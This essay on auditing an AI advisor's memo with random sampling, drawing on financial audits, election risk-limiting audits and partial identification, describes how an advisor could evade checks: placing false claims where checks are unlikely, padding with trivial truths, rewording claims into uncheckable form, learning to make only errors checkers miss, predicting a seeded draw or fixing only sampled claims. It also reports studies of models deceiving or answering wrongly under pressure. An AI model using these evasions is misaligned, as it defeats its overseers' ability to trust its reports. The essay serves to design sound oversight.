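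Much of this excess comes from small taints. When items were overstated by 50% to 70%, the average bound was at most about twice the benchmark, and usually much closer to it. If the staff treat every false claim as entirely false, the Stringer bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound multiplied by the total weight. The Stringer bound's reputation for excessive caution therefore matters less when checking a memo than when auditing a ledger.

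The alternatives also have weaknesses. Berger and colleagues propose a bound whose coverage is usually closer to 95%, but it cannot be calculated when the sample contains no errors, which is the result a leader hopes for. When errors were rare and a few were total, the bound was high enough only about 86% of the time. Janusz combined monetary unit sampling with intervals that assume a normal distribution, but these intervals also fell short of their stated confidence for most of the accounts tested.

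Letting errors cancel out is even riskier. Some auditors use a version of the Stringer bound that subtracts understatements from overstatements. In simulations by Berger and colleagues, that bound was at least as large as the true error as little as 68% of the time. This is a reason for the staff not to let a claim that undersells the port offset one that oversells it.

### When the advisor influences the weights

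In monetary unit sampling, the values in a company's own books determine each item's chance of selection. The company can therefore influence which items are checked, but overstating an asset to look richer makes that asset more likely to be selected. The method is much weaker against understatement, because an understated item is less likely to be selected and its error can exceed its recorded value. As *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* notes, an item recorded at zero is never selected, so auditors have to examine such items separately.

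A false claim in a memo does not raise its own weight in this way. Suppose ten false claims each deserve a weight of 20, for a total of 200 out of 1,000. A sample of 30 draws would miss them all only 0.1% of the time. If the staff instead ask the advisor to rate each claim's importance, and it rates those ten at 2 each and others higher so that the total stays at 1,000, the sample would miss them all 55% of the time. The bound of 95 units would be correct for the weights the staff used, since the false claims carry only 20 units, but it would not be a useful guide to the 200 units those claims deserved.

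This can happen even if the advisor is honest. If it wrongly believes the harbour never freezes, it may well rate its claims about ice as unimportant. Even if nobody asks it for weights, it can influence them by putting some claims in the summary and others in an appendix. The staff should therefore set the weights themselves before they check anything, and give every claim some minimum weight. They may not know which claims the plan depends on, so they could hedge by drawing half the sample without weights.

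The staff can still use an AI system's opinion about which claims look doubtful. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates an item's share of the total value from its chance of selection, which monetary unit sampling combines. The share determines how much an error in the item matters, while the auditor can raise the chance of selection for items that an AI system scores as suspicious. The method corrects for the unequal chances, so the guarantee holds however poor the scores are. Good scores make the estimate more precise. Useless scores do little harm because the method adjusts to reduce their effect on the estimate. A leader could let an AI system influence where the staff look, as long as the staff decide how much each claim matters.

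### How audit firms set sample sizes

The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, published in November 2023, compares the methods of Britain's seven largest audit firms. The firms first rate the risk that an account is wrong, then require more confidence for riskier accounts. The table applies their typical confidence levels to a long memo with a tolerable error rate of 10%, when the staff have no evidence besides the sample.

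| Risk | Confidence the firms require | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 90–95% | 22–29 |
| High | 80–90% | 16–22 |
| Medium | 70% | 12 |
| Low | 33–50% | 4–7 |

The FRC also gave all seven firms the same case: a £31.5 million account with significant risk, a limit of £1.2 million and no other evidence. Their calculators produced samples of 71 to 79 items. The rule of three gives 79, so the firms seem to use much the same statistics as the staff would. In the American survey by Christensen and colleagues, most samples for testing amounts had between 10 and 100 items, and monetary unit sampling was the dominant statistical method.

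Firms accept low confidence from a sample when other evidence supports the account. The PCAOB offers a formula for this:

acceptable sample risk = overall risk / (inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk)

Inherent risk is how prone the account is to serious misstatement. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss such a misstatement, and analytical risk is the chance that the auditor's other tests miss it. If the target for overall risk is 5%, and these three risks are 100%, 50% and 30%, the sample can have a risk of incorrect acceptance of up to 33%.

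The staff could use the formula if a second AI has checked the memo. Suppose they think the second AI would miss an excessive error rate half the time. The sample may then carry a risk of 10% instead of 5%, and 22 clean checks would be enough instead of 29. But if the second AI shares the advisor's mistakes and notices nothing, the overall risk is 10%, twice what the leader wanted.

Auditors often make this kind of mistake. In several inspections, the FRC found teams that had overestimated their other evidence and drawn samples too small to support a conclusion. They usually hadn't explained why they trusted that evidence. The review's illustration is also questionable. It adds 60% confidence from a company's controls to 30% from a sample to reach the required 90%. By the PCAOB's formula, the remaining risks of 40% and 70% multiply to 28%, which leaves 72% confidence. Reaching 90% would take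 75% confidence from the sample, which at a tolerable error rate of 10% means 14 checks with no errors instead of 4.

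## Claims that cannot be checked

The bounds so far apply only to claims that the staff could have drawn. The fuel memo also contains 100 uncheckable claims, such as a prediction of what a foreign supplier will do if prices rise, and these had no chance of selection. A random sample supports conclusions about the claims it leaves out when chance alone excludes them. These 100 were excluded because they could not be checked, so the sample sets no limit on how many of them are false.

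### The worst case for the whole memo

After 30 clean checks, up to 17 of the 200 checkable claims may be false. If all 100 uncheckable claims are false too, the memo has 117 false claims out of 300, or 39%. It may also have none. Checking more of the checkable claims would barely lower this maximum. Even if the staff verified all 200 and found every one true, the 100 uncheckable claims could still all be false, which is 33% of the total.

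The economist Charles Manski developed a general approach to such problems, called partial identification. The analyst first works out every answer that fits the data, assuming nothing about the missing part, then adds assumptions and sees how far each one narrows the range. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the range for the rate of an event when some outcomes are unobservable. If q is the observable share of the population and r is the rate within that share, then

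r × q ≤ overall rate ≤ r × q + (1 − q)

The range is 1 − q wide, whatever the sample size. For the memo, that is 100/300, or 33 percentage points, before sampling error.

Manski and Molinari applied this method early in the pandemic in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020). By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test. Without assumptions about untested people, the infection rate could have been anywhere in a range more than 99 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since most places tested only those with symptoms or an infected contact. This assumption, together with assumed limits on how often the tests missed infections, lowered the upper limit on the infection rate to 51.7%.

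A similar assumption is less useful for the memo, because the uncheckable claims are probably false at least as often as the checkable ones. Assuming so raises the minimum number of errors but not the maximum. If three of the 30 sampled claims were false, the memo would have at least 7 false checkable claims, and the assumption would add at least 4 false uncheckable ones. The maximum would still be 145, from 45 checkable claims and all 100 uncheckable ones.

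The 8.5% bound covers only the checkable claims. Reporting it for the whole memo would be similar to a substitution that Manski (2025) criticises in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. He says that when economists cannot credibly estimate the quantity that matters for a policy, they often estimate a different one that they can.

### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. They need to know who has the disease, but the definitive procedure may be too invasive or expensive to perform on everyone, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. For prostate cancer, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above a threshold, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer.

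If researchers judge a diagnostic test only by the patients who had the definitive procedure, the result suffers from verification bias. The count leaves out most of the cases the test missed, so the test seems to catch a larger share of cases than it does. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this selection also makes the test look worse than it is at identifying healthy people. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised.

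The staff could make this mistake when judging a second AI that checks the memo. Suppose the second AI flags 20 of the 200 checkable claims. The staff verify all 20 and find ten false, then verify a random 18 of the other 180 and find one false. Among the verified claims, the AI flagged ten of the 11 false ones, or 91%. But one false claim in the sample of 18 suggests about ten among all 180, so the AI probably flagged only about half of the memo's false checkable claims.

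This correction is a simple version of a method by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. It scales up the verified cases separately for each test result, assuming that verified and unverified cases with the same result are alike. The estimate can depend on very few cases. If the staff had found no errors among the 18, the estimated catch rate would have been 100%, and if they had found two, 33%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found such corrections unreliable when there are few false negatives (cases the test missed).

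The staff have no verified cases among the 100 uncheckable claims to extrapolate from. They could apply the rate of one in 18 to any of these that the AI passed, but only if they assume the rate is the same for checkable and uncheckable claims.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The table shows how much a leader could gain, after 30 clean checks, by assuming a ratio between the two error rates.

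| Assumed error rate of the uncheckable claims | Most false claims in the memo |
|---|---|
| Same as the checkable claims | 25 (8%) |
| Twice as high | 34 (11%) |
| Five times as high | 59 (20%) |
| No assumption | 117 (39%) |

Checkable and uncheckable claims could plausibly have equal error rates if the reason a claim is uncheckable has nothing to do with whether the advisor got it right. If a flood destroyed half of the port's files after the advisor had read them, claims based on the lost files are probably as accurate as claims based on the rest. Equal rates are less plausible for claims about what the supplier will do next winter, because the advisor couldn't look up the answer either. Manski notes that no data can refute the assumption that missing outcomes resemble observed ones. For COVID-19, he and Molinari would have found equal infection rates among tested and untested people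 credible only if health authorities had chosen whom to test at random.

A known ratio other than one would also give a usable bound, but it would need evidence to support it. In the mental health experiment, GPT-4o's fabrication rate was almost five times as high for the two less-studied disorders as for depression. However, the researchers could check all of those citations, so the ratio measures the effect of obscurity, not checkability.

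If no one has measured how much more often uncheckable claims are false than checkable ones, the leader can work out how high the ratio of the two error rates would have to be to change the decision. If the leader would accept 45 false claims out of 300, the memo is acceptable as long as the ratio is no more than about 3.3. Advisers who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree that it is below 3.3.

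If the leader instead assumed that the advisor is honest about everything, the range would narrow less than it might seem, because an honest advisor could still be wrong about all 100 claims. A study on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes honesty (saying what you believe) from accuracy (believing what is true).

Honesty would help more if the advisor could also estimate its uncertainty accurately. Suppose it gave each of the 100 uncheckable claims a probability of being true, and these averaged 85%. If the probabilities were right on average, about 15 of the claims would be false. The staff could test the advisor's probabilities on checkable claims by seeing whether about 85% of those rated 85% likely were true. But they would still have to assume that the probabilities are as accurate for the claims they cannot check.

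There is also evidence that an AI system's honesty depends on the situation. In the Anthropic study, which covered eight families of models, models sometimes contradicted facts that they stated correctly in response to neutral prompts. In other tests that Anthropic described, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user would misuse the right ones. An advisor that is honest about berths may therefore be less honest about a subject if it is under pressure to give a particular answer.

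### The case that reliability carries over

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people can extend trust from questions with known answers to harder ones. His proposal is to test ways of reasoning instead of individual answers:

1. Researchers write down rules of good reasoning and measure how well AI systems that follow them answer questions with known answers. They prefer a few simple rules, because a long enough list could simply contain the answers.
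2. They train an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
3. They apply the rules to questions that nobody can check directly.

Shulman gives the Registered Report, a study that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results, as an example of a rule that has been shown to work. He says that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals may replicate, but Registered Reports seem to replicate about as often as their statistics imply they should.

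He also suggests looking for consequences that can be checked when a claim is hard to judge. An article can mislead people using only true statements, but researchers can test whether its readers end up with false beliefs about documented facts. Similarly, the staff can't verify that a supplier "will put long-term customers first", but they can look up whom it supplied during the last shortage.

The staff could also test the advisor on past events. Shulman asks whether an AI with only the data available in 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics. Similarly, the staff could give the advisor only documents from before an earlier price rise and ask what the supplier would do, though the advisor may already know the outcome from its training. Shulman adds that major events provide few independent tests because there is only one history. For example, an AI trained on the right answer about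 quantum mechanics has also learned something about nuclear weapons.

Shulman expects this approach to answer hard questions better than people do now, probably by a wide margin. That is a reason to consult such an advisor, but we cannot infer from it how many of the advisor's 100 uncheckable claims are false.

The post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* called for experiments on whether a model trained to be honest where humans can check stays honest where they cannot. Some recent experiments bear on this question:

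- *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction, which scores a model's answers by how well they help to predict other models' answers. One of four copies of the model Llama-3.1-8B had instructions to deceive. Training on the scores, without any correct answers, recovered most of the accuracy lost to deception training.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model when an evaluation found that the text it had been given supported its answer. The model became much more faithful to the supplied text on a benchmark it had not trained on, with a small loss of accuracy on the original tasks.
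- *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit to false answers they had just given to factual questions. The paper offers this as initial evidence that such training can also make models more willing to reveal hidden objectives.

These results suggest that training on one set of questions can improve behaviour on others. They are weaker evidence that an advisor's uncheckable claims are true. Peer prediction countered deliberate deception, but four copies of a model that had all learned the same wrong fact might agree on it. The benchmark in the second experiment rewards models for following a text that contradicts what they know, so an advisor that did well on it might repeat an error in a port handbook.

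The third method can reveal only objectives that a model can put into words. *Spilling the Beans* also cautions that objectives acquired in training may behave differently from those given in a prompt. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the method also increased a model's factual errors on questions similar to its training examples, so a leader could get an advisor that produces more falsehoods, even if it is more candid about them.

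Measuring honesty is difficult too. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that many models built to test lie detectors do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so it is unclear what earlier successes and failures at detecting their lies mean. More generally, researchers need to know the right answers to measure whether an experiment worked, so they use checkable questions as stand-ins for uncheckable ones. The checkable questions may be easier for the models in ways that the experiments cannot reveal.

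### The case that uncheckable claims are worse

Accurate answers to checkable questions do not show whether a model tells the truth or says what its trainers believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines training a model on questions for which the trainers have a perfect list of answers. Both kinds of model would get full marks, so the training would not favor either. If the list contains mistakes, the model that says what the trainers believe scores higher. The two would differ on questions where the trainers' beliefs are wrong, including some that nobody can check.

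A model might also learn to produce what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models obvious examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models' ability to separate truth from plausibility came and went during training instead of improving steadily. If most of the memo's checkable claims are unsurprising, finding no errors in a sample of them is weak evidence about the surprising ones.

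In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason to expect more errors on rarely mentioned facts. They study base models, which have been trained only to imitate a large body of text. They first prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as telling them from invalid ones. They then consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from a pattern.

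Their result depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This rate is also an estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how often a new example would concern a fact that the training data never mentioned. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More exactly, with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

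Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. With 100 million examples and δ = 0, a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 18%.

The theorem does not give an error rate for the memo. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models, since a finished system can say "I don't know". Obscure facts are often hard to verify, so they are probably overrepresented among the uncheckable claims. But some are easy to check, like the number of berths at a small port, and even a much-discussed subject can be uncheckable, like a foreign government's intentions.

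Further training of the base model does not necessarily fix this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure of an answer scores better on average by guessing. They propose telling models to answer only when they are, for example, more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. This could make an advisor more cautious in general, but graders can't penalise wrong answers they don't recognise as wrong.

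People can also be much less accurate where nobody can check them. Danish taxpayers underreported a much larger share of their self-reported income than of the income that employers and banks also reported.

The evidence makes equal error rates for checkable and uncheckable claims a poor default assumption for the memo. It does not show how much higher the rate is for uncheckable claims, and someone would have to verify some of them to find out.

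### Paying to check a few hard claims

With more time or money, the staff could verify many of the claims they cannot check now. An engineer could travel abroad to inspect a supplier's storage tanks, or a government might declassify a fuel contract in five years.

A leader who can't pay for 100 such investigations may be able to pay for ten. If the staff choose ten claims at random and all ten prove true, that result puts an upper limit on how many of the 100 are likely to be false. The table shows how much this helps. It uses a 5% risk of error for the whole memo, split into 2.5% for each sample where there are two.

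| Checks, all with clean results | Most false claims in the memo |
|---|---|
| 30 checkable claims | 117 (39%) |
| 40 checkable claims | 112 (37%) |
| 30 checkable and 10 uncheckable claims | 50 (17%) |
| The same, if 40 of the uncheckable claims can never be verified | 78 (26%) |

Ten more ordinary checks would lower the worst case by only five claims, while the ten expensive ones lower it by 67. In the last row, the staff draw the ten claims for expensive checks from the 60 that someone could eventually verify, and the other 40 remain unknown. Those 40 might include a claim about what the supplier would do if prices rose, which no one can check if prices stay flat.

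The staff need to draw the ten claims before they know which will be easiest to settle. If they check whatever becomes public, verification bias returns, because a government may release harmless files before embarrassing ones. Some of the claims they draw may never be resolved. They would count those as false under the auditors' rule for items that nobody can examine, which is safe but raises the bound on false claims. If all ten claims prove true, the 95% upper bound on the number of false claims among the 100 uncheckable ones is 24. If eight prove true and two remain unresolved, it is 49.

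Most of these results will arrive too late for the current decision, but they can help the leader judge later memos. Suppose that over several years the staff find 12 errors in 100 expensive checks and 9 errors in 300 ordinary ones. The error rates are 12% and 3%, a ratio of four. Even with that many checks, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 9, and the provider may have updated the advisor in the meantime. Still, this rough estimate is a better basis for a decision than an assumed ratio.

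The leader could hedge by splitting this winter's fuel between the port and the road. Manski recommends choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. Suppose the port would save $6 million compared with the road if the uncheckable claims about suppliers are true, and cost $3 million more if they are false. Sending everything by road risks a regret of $6 million, and sending everything by port risks $3 million. If costs rise in proportion to the fuel sent, sending two thirds by port and one third by road limits the regret to $2 million whether or not the claims are true.

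## Random selection against an advisor that anticipates checks

An adaptive advisor knows about the checks and may put its false claims where it expects nobody to look. The bounds in earlier sections took the false claims as given, but they still hold against such an advisor if the staff fix the list of claims before the draw, the advisor cannot predict the draw, and the draw can pick any claim on the list.

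### Why the advisor's strategy makes no difference

Suppose the advisor knows that the staff will check 30 of the memo's 200 checkable claims, and it wants 18 false claims to go undetected. It can choose which 18 to falsify, but every set of 30 claims is still equally likely to be checked. The chance that the check misses all 18 is therefore 4.6%, the same as for 18 honest mistakes, because it depends only on how many claims are false.

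The advisor gains nothing by spreading false claims across the memo, moving them to an appendix or making them sound plausible. Including more than 18 would lower its chance of a clean result. If it picked the number at random, from 18 upwards, its chance would be an average of figures that are all 4.6% or less. So no strategy gives the advisor more than a 4.6% chance of including 18 or more false claims and still getting a clean result, and the upper bound of 17 still holds.

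The bound limits the number of false claims but doesn't account for how much harm each one does. An advisor that made only two false claims would go undetected 72% of the time. The calculation also assumes that checkers recognise every false claim they check.

### How election audits fix the records first

Election officials need a guarantee of this kind because someone may have tampered with the count. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, continuing to a full hand count if necessary. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops early when the reported outcome is wrong. The limit applies whatever caused the error, including software bugs and deliberate fraud. Texas officials quoted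 in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) say that sixteen American states already use such audits.

The order of events is what protects the audit. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) sets out these steps for counties whose machines keep a record of each ballot:

1. At least 32 days before the election, the state publishes the risk limit, which can be no higher than 5% for a statewide contest.
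2. By the tenth day after the election, each county confirms that it has as many electronic records as paper ballot cards. It uploads the records with a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. On the thirteenth day, people at a public meeting roll a 10-sided die at least 20 times. The digits form a "seed".
4. A program with a published method turns the seed into a list of ballots, which the state publishes by midnight.
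5. Boards nominated by the political parties compare those paper ballots with the electronic records. If the evidence falls short of the risk limit, the state draws more ballots.

Nobody can know on the tenth day which ballots will be selected on the thirteenth, and by then nobody can change the records unnoticed. The program always produces the same list from the same seed, so any observer can repeat the selection. Colorado's 2025 seed was 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

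The work involved is modest. After the 2026 primary, Boulder County had to check 289 of about 100,000 ballots and found no discrepancies (*Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit*, 2026). Under Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit, an audit that finds no discrepancies can stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's margin as a share of all ballots cast.

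One example is the 2011 mayoral election in Merced, California. The margin was 192 votes out of 7,120 ballots, or 2.7%, so auditing 178 ballots would have been enough. The auditors drew 198 to allow for minor errors, and all of them matched. Moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two, so the outcome could have been wrong only if at least 96 ballots were wrong. A sample of 198 would have missed all 96 only about 7% of the time.

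### The same procedure for a memo

To copy this procedure, the staff need three 10-sided dice. They number the claims from 0 to 199 and give a hash of the list to someone outside the office, which commits them to the list without revealing a secret memo. They then roll the dice to get a number from 0 to 999, divide it by 200, and take the remainder as the number of the claim to check. Each claim corresponds to five of the 1,000 results, so all claims are equally likely to be chosen. If they skip repeats, they will need about 32 rolls to select 30 claims.

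Someone on the staff may also want the memo to pass. With ten false claims in the memo, a random sample is clean 19% of the time, but a person who secretly draws five samples and reports the best one gets a clean result 65% of the time. For this reason, *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for election audits, says officials should select the seed only once. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends that they also commit in advance to how they will generate the seed. In Merced, each of the four people present contributed two digits. If the port's supporters and opponents on the staff both contribute digits without first seeing each other's, neither side can rig the draw alone.

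### Choosing what to check after the advisor has answered

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, arrived at the same order of events while thinking about how to train AI systems. Developers usually collect examples, train a system on them and then put it to use. The examples may go out of date or contain patterns that do not hold in practice. An advisor trained on corrections to last year's memos, for instance, might assume that the railway works.

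*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes that people evaluate a random subset of an AI system's decisions and use the results for further training. They choose whether to evaluate each decision only after the system has made it. If the system cannot predict the choice, there can be no noticeable difference between the evaluated decisions and the rest. A system that does well on the evaluated decisions must therefore do well on the others.

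Christiano expects this to be overkill for most purposes and would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographic random numbers for it. He values it because it takes fairly few resources and should still work for very capable systems. But the argument guarantees only that the two groups are alike. If the evaluators can't recognise a false statement about a contract, the system can make such statements undetected in both groups.

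### Advice that continues during the checks

A memo is a fixed list of claims, but an advisor may answer questions all winter and see which answers the staff check. The staff can handle this by rolling two 10-sided dice after each claim and checking the claim if the result is between 00 and 14. Each false claim then has a 15% chance of being checked, whatever the advisor has learned from earlier checks. The chance that the advisor makes 19 or more false claims and none gets checked is at most 0.85^19, or 4.6%. If the staff find no errors all winter, the 95% upper bound is therefore 18 false claims, however many claims the advisor made.

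Other conclusions from such a sample can be badly wrong. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) describes an adversary that supplies numbers between 0 and 1 and learns after each one whether it entered the sample. It starts with 0.5 and always picks the middle of the remaining range, going higher if the last number was sampled and lower if it wasn't. The sample therefore contains exactly the smallest numbers in the series. If the numbers were delivery costs, the typical cost in the sample would be far too low.

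This attack requires unrealistically precise numbers when the series is long. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that a large enough sample still gives a good estimate of the share of items in any one category chosen in advance, such as false claims. By their formula, estimating an error rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 checks. For a fixed list, the usual approximation gives about 100, though the proof may overstate the difference. The staff could avoid the problem by waiting until spring to tell the advisor which claims they checked, but then it might repeat an error all winter that they could have corrected in November.

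### Predictable checks

If the staff check only numbers, an advisor can keep its numbers accurate and put its false claims elsewhere. Suppose 120 of the memo's 200 claims are numbers, all accurate, and 20 of the other 80 are false. Thirty checks of numbers will find nothing, although a tenth of the memo's claims are false. Thirty checks drawn at random from all 200 would find at least one false claim 97% of the time.

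The staff can fix this by drawing claims from every topic, but claims other than numbers may take longer to check. If checking a number takes ten minutes and checking any other claim takes an hour, 30 numbers take five hours and 30 random claims take about 15. With only five hours, the staff would do better to check ten random claims, which would give them a 66% chance of catching at least one of the 20 false claims. A clean result would still allow for up to 50 false claims in the memo, but that limit would apply to the whole list.

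A random draw can be predictable too. If the staff use the date as the seed for a well-known program, an advisor that can run code can work out the sample before it writes the memo. It could then put true claims in the 30 positions that will be checked and false ones in the other 170. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) warns of the same danger in elections if anyone learns the seed before officials have fixed the order of the ballots. The staff can easily prevent this by rolling dice after they have numbered the claims.

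### Changes made after the draw

KPMG, whose report on AI agents had many faulty citations, also audits companies, and the PCAOB inspects a selection of those audits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, said in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* that the PCAOB had found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. KPMG staff later obtained the confidential list of inspections planned for 2016 and reviewed and revised the working papers for some of those audits, although the firm had already issued its audit reports. The SEC found that this substantially improved KPMG's inspection results.

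The better results gave no information about the audits not on the list. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

An advisor could do the same with a memo. If 40 of its 200 claims are false, a random sample of 30 contains six of them on average. If the advisor learned beforehand which claims were in the sample and corrected only those six, the audit would find no errors and give an upper bound of 17 false claims, although 34 remained.

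Committing to the list prevents this. In Merced, the auditors posted the electronic record of every ballot online before the draw so that anyone could confirm that the records did not change. *Trusting What You Cannot See* applies the idea to AI computation. The provider sends the customer hashes of intermediate results as it works, and the customer decides only later which parts to verify. The provider has to store all the results, whereas the staff only need to keep a copy of the list. For the staff, the main drawback is delay. If a tanker becomes unavailable during the checks, any update to the memo requires a new draw.

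The staff can also reveal the sample by accident. If they ask the advisor for its source for claim 57, it learns that they are checking claim 57. It might then say that it meant something different by "deep-water berth" than they assumed. They should ask for all 200 sources before the draw, though this makes the memo longer. They should also settle what ambiguous claims mean before the draw, just as Lindeman and Stark require officials to set the rules for reading unclear ballots before an audit begins.

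### Padding with trivial truths

Padding a memo with trivial truths affects more than its error rate. The table shows the effect of adding 100 trivial truths to a memo with 100 claims, ten of them false.

| | Original memo | Padded memo |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 200 |
| False claims | 10 | 10 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that 30 checks find at least one | 98% | 81% |
| Most false claims possible after 30 clean checks | 8 | 17 |

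The bound is still correct for the padded list, but it allows about twice as many false claims. With the 100 trivial claims added, the staff would need 60 clean checks instead of 30 to bring the limit back to eight.

Striking out irrelevant claims before the draw takes less work, but someone must still spend an hour or two reading, and they may mistake a claim that matters, such as one about ice, for background and remove it. Giving doubtful claims a low weight, as in monetary unit sampling, is safer than deleting them. The leader could also limit the memo to 100 claims, though a complicated plan may need more. Setting the tolerable error rate as a number of false claims instead of a percentage takes no extra work and makes the effect of padding visible.

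### Moving false claims out of reach

An advisor is least likely to be caught in a false claim that nobody can check. It might replace "the port can unload 9,000 tonnes a day" with "the port should cope comfortably with winter demand". If it rewrites all ten false claims like this, the fuel memo has 190 checkable claims, all of them true, and 110 uncheckable ones. Every sample will be clean, but the maximum number of false claims the memo could contain after 30 clean checks rises from 117 to 126.

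The staff could watch for a rising share of uncheckable claims, but they would need many memos to detect it. If a third of the advisor's claims are normally uncheckable and the number varies by chance, a memo of 300 claims will have 100 uncheckable ones on average, but the count will often differ from that by eight or more. Ten extra in a single memo would not stand out, though an average of ten extra over ten memos probably would.

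A stricter rule would count any fact the plan relies on as false unless the advisor states it in checkable form. The advisor would then have to give a number for the port's capacity. But the leader also wants to know what the foreign supplier will do if prices rise, and no one can put that in checkable form. Applying the rule to such forecasts would penalise the advisor for useful judgement, so the leader would have to exempt them and pay for occasional expensive checks instead.

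### Errors the checkers cannot see

An advisor that learns from corrections may end up making only the errors that its checkers miss, even if it does not intend to deceive them. Suppose each memo of 200 claims starts with 14 wrong numbers and six false statements about contracts, and the checker recognises only the wrong numbers, so it catches 70% of the errors. Training on the corrections gradually removes the wrong numbers. This lowers the true error rate from 10% to 3%, but the checker catches none of the errors that remain.

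If the staff then check 30 claims in each of 20 memos, they will find no errors in 600 checks. By the rule of three, the rate of visible errors is at most 0.5%. Dividing by the old catch rate of 70% gives an upper bound of 0.7%, less than a quarter of the true rate.

Someone with different expertise could find the remaining errors. If 60 of each memo's claims concern contracts, samples from four memos contain about 36 of those claims. A lawyer who checked them would have a 98% chance of finding at least one false claim, and the work would take 36 hours at an hour per claim. Planting known false claims would also reveal the problem if some of them are about contracts. Someone has to write new ones each time, because checkers may remember the old ones.

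Checkers can also report errors that don't exist. In November 2026, counties in Wyoming counted some ballots by hand to test their voting machines. Campbell County found ten discrepancies, all mistakes by the people counting, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). If the staff sent mistakes like these to the advisor as corrections, they would teach it to repeat false claims. A second person should recheck every reported error, which adds little work when errors are rare.

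No checker can help if the advisor controls the evidence. Lindeman and Stark write that an election audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. If the advisor also maintains the port's database, someone who checks a claim against that database is only comparing it with the advisor's own records. The staff would need the harbour master's original papers or a visit to the port, which may turn a ten-minute check into a day's work.

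### One false claim that decides everything

Sampling suits elections because every ballot counts equally. At least 96 ballots had to be wrong to change the result in Merced, but a single false claim about the depth of the port's channel could ruin the fuel plan. An advisor trying to steer the leader toward the port would need only that false claim, and 30 random checks would catch it 15% of the time.

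In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano gives a more extreme example. Someone asks an AI system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the person asks the same question about each half of the range and tests whether the answers are consistent. The person then picks one half, splits it again, and continues down to a single number, which is easy to check by hand.

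If the system wrongly believes that 1 is prime but is right about every other number, its answers are all consistent, but the final one is wrong. Only one check in 8,000 ends on the number 1, so the system will probably repeat the error thousands of times before anyone corrects it. Christiano concludes that people need a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

This is another reason to verify a memo's decisive claims individually, and Lindeman and Stark likewise allow election officials to add targeted checks to random ones. It is hard to know which claims are decisive. The advisor could name five when it submits the memo, but it might omit the one that matters. A second AI system and an official who prefers the road could each name five more.

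If there is no overlap, that uses 15 of the 30 checks and leaves 15 for a random sample of the other 185 claims. A clean sample of 15 allows for up to 32 false claims among those 185, compared with 17 in the full list when all 30 checks are random. This limit is much weaker, but probably worth accepting when a single false claim can ruin the plan. If the staff can't identify the decisive claims, the leader can still hedge by sending some fuel by road.

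### Average accuracy and high stakes

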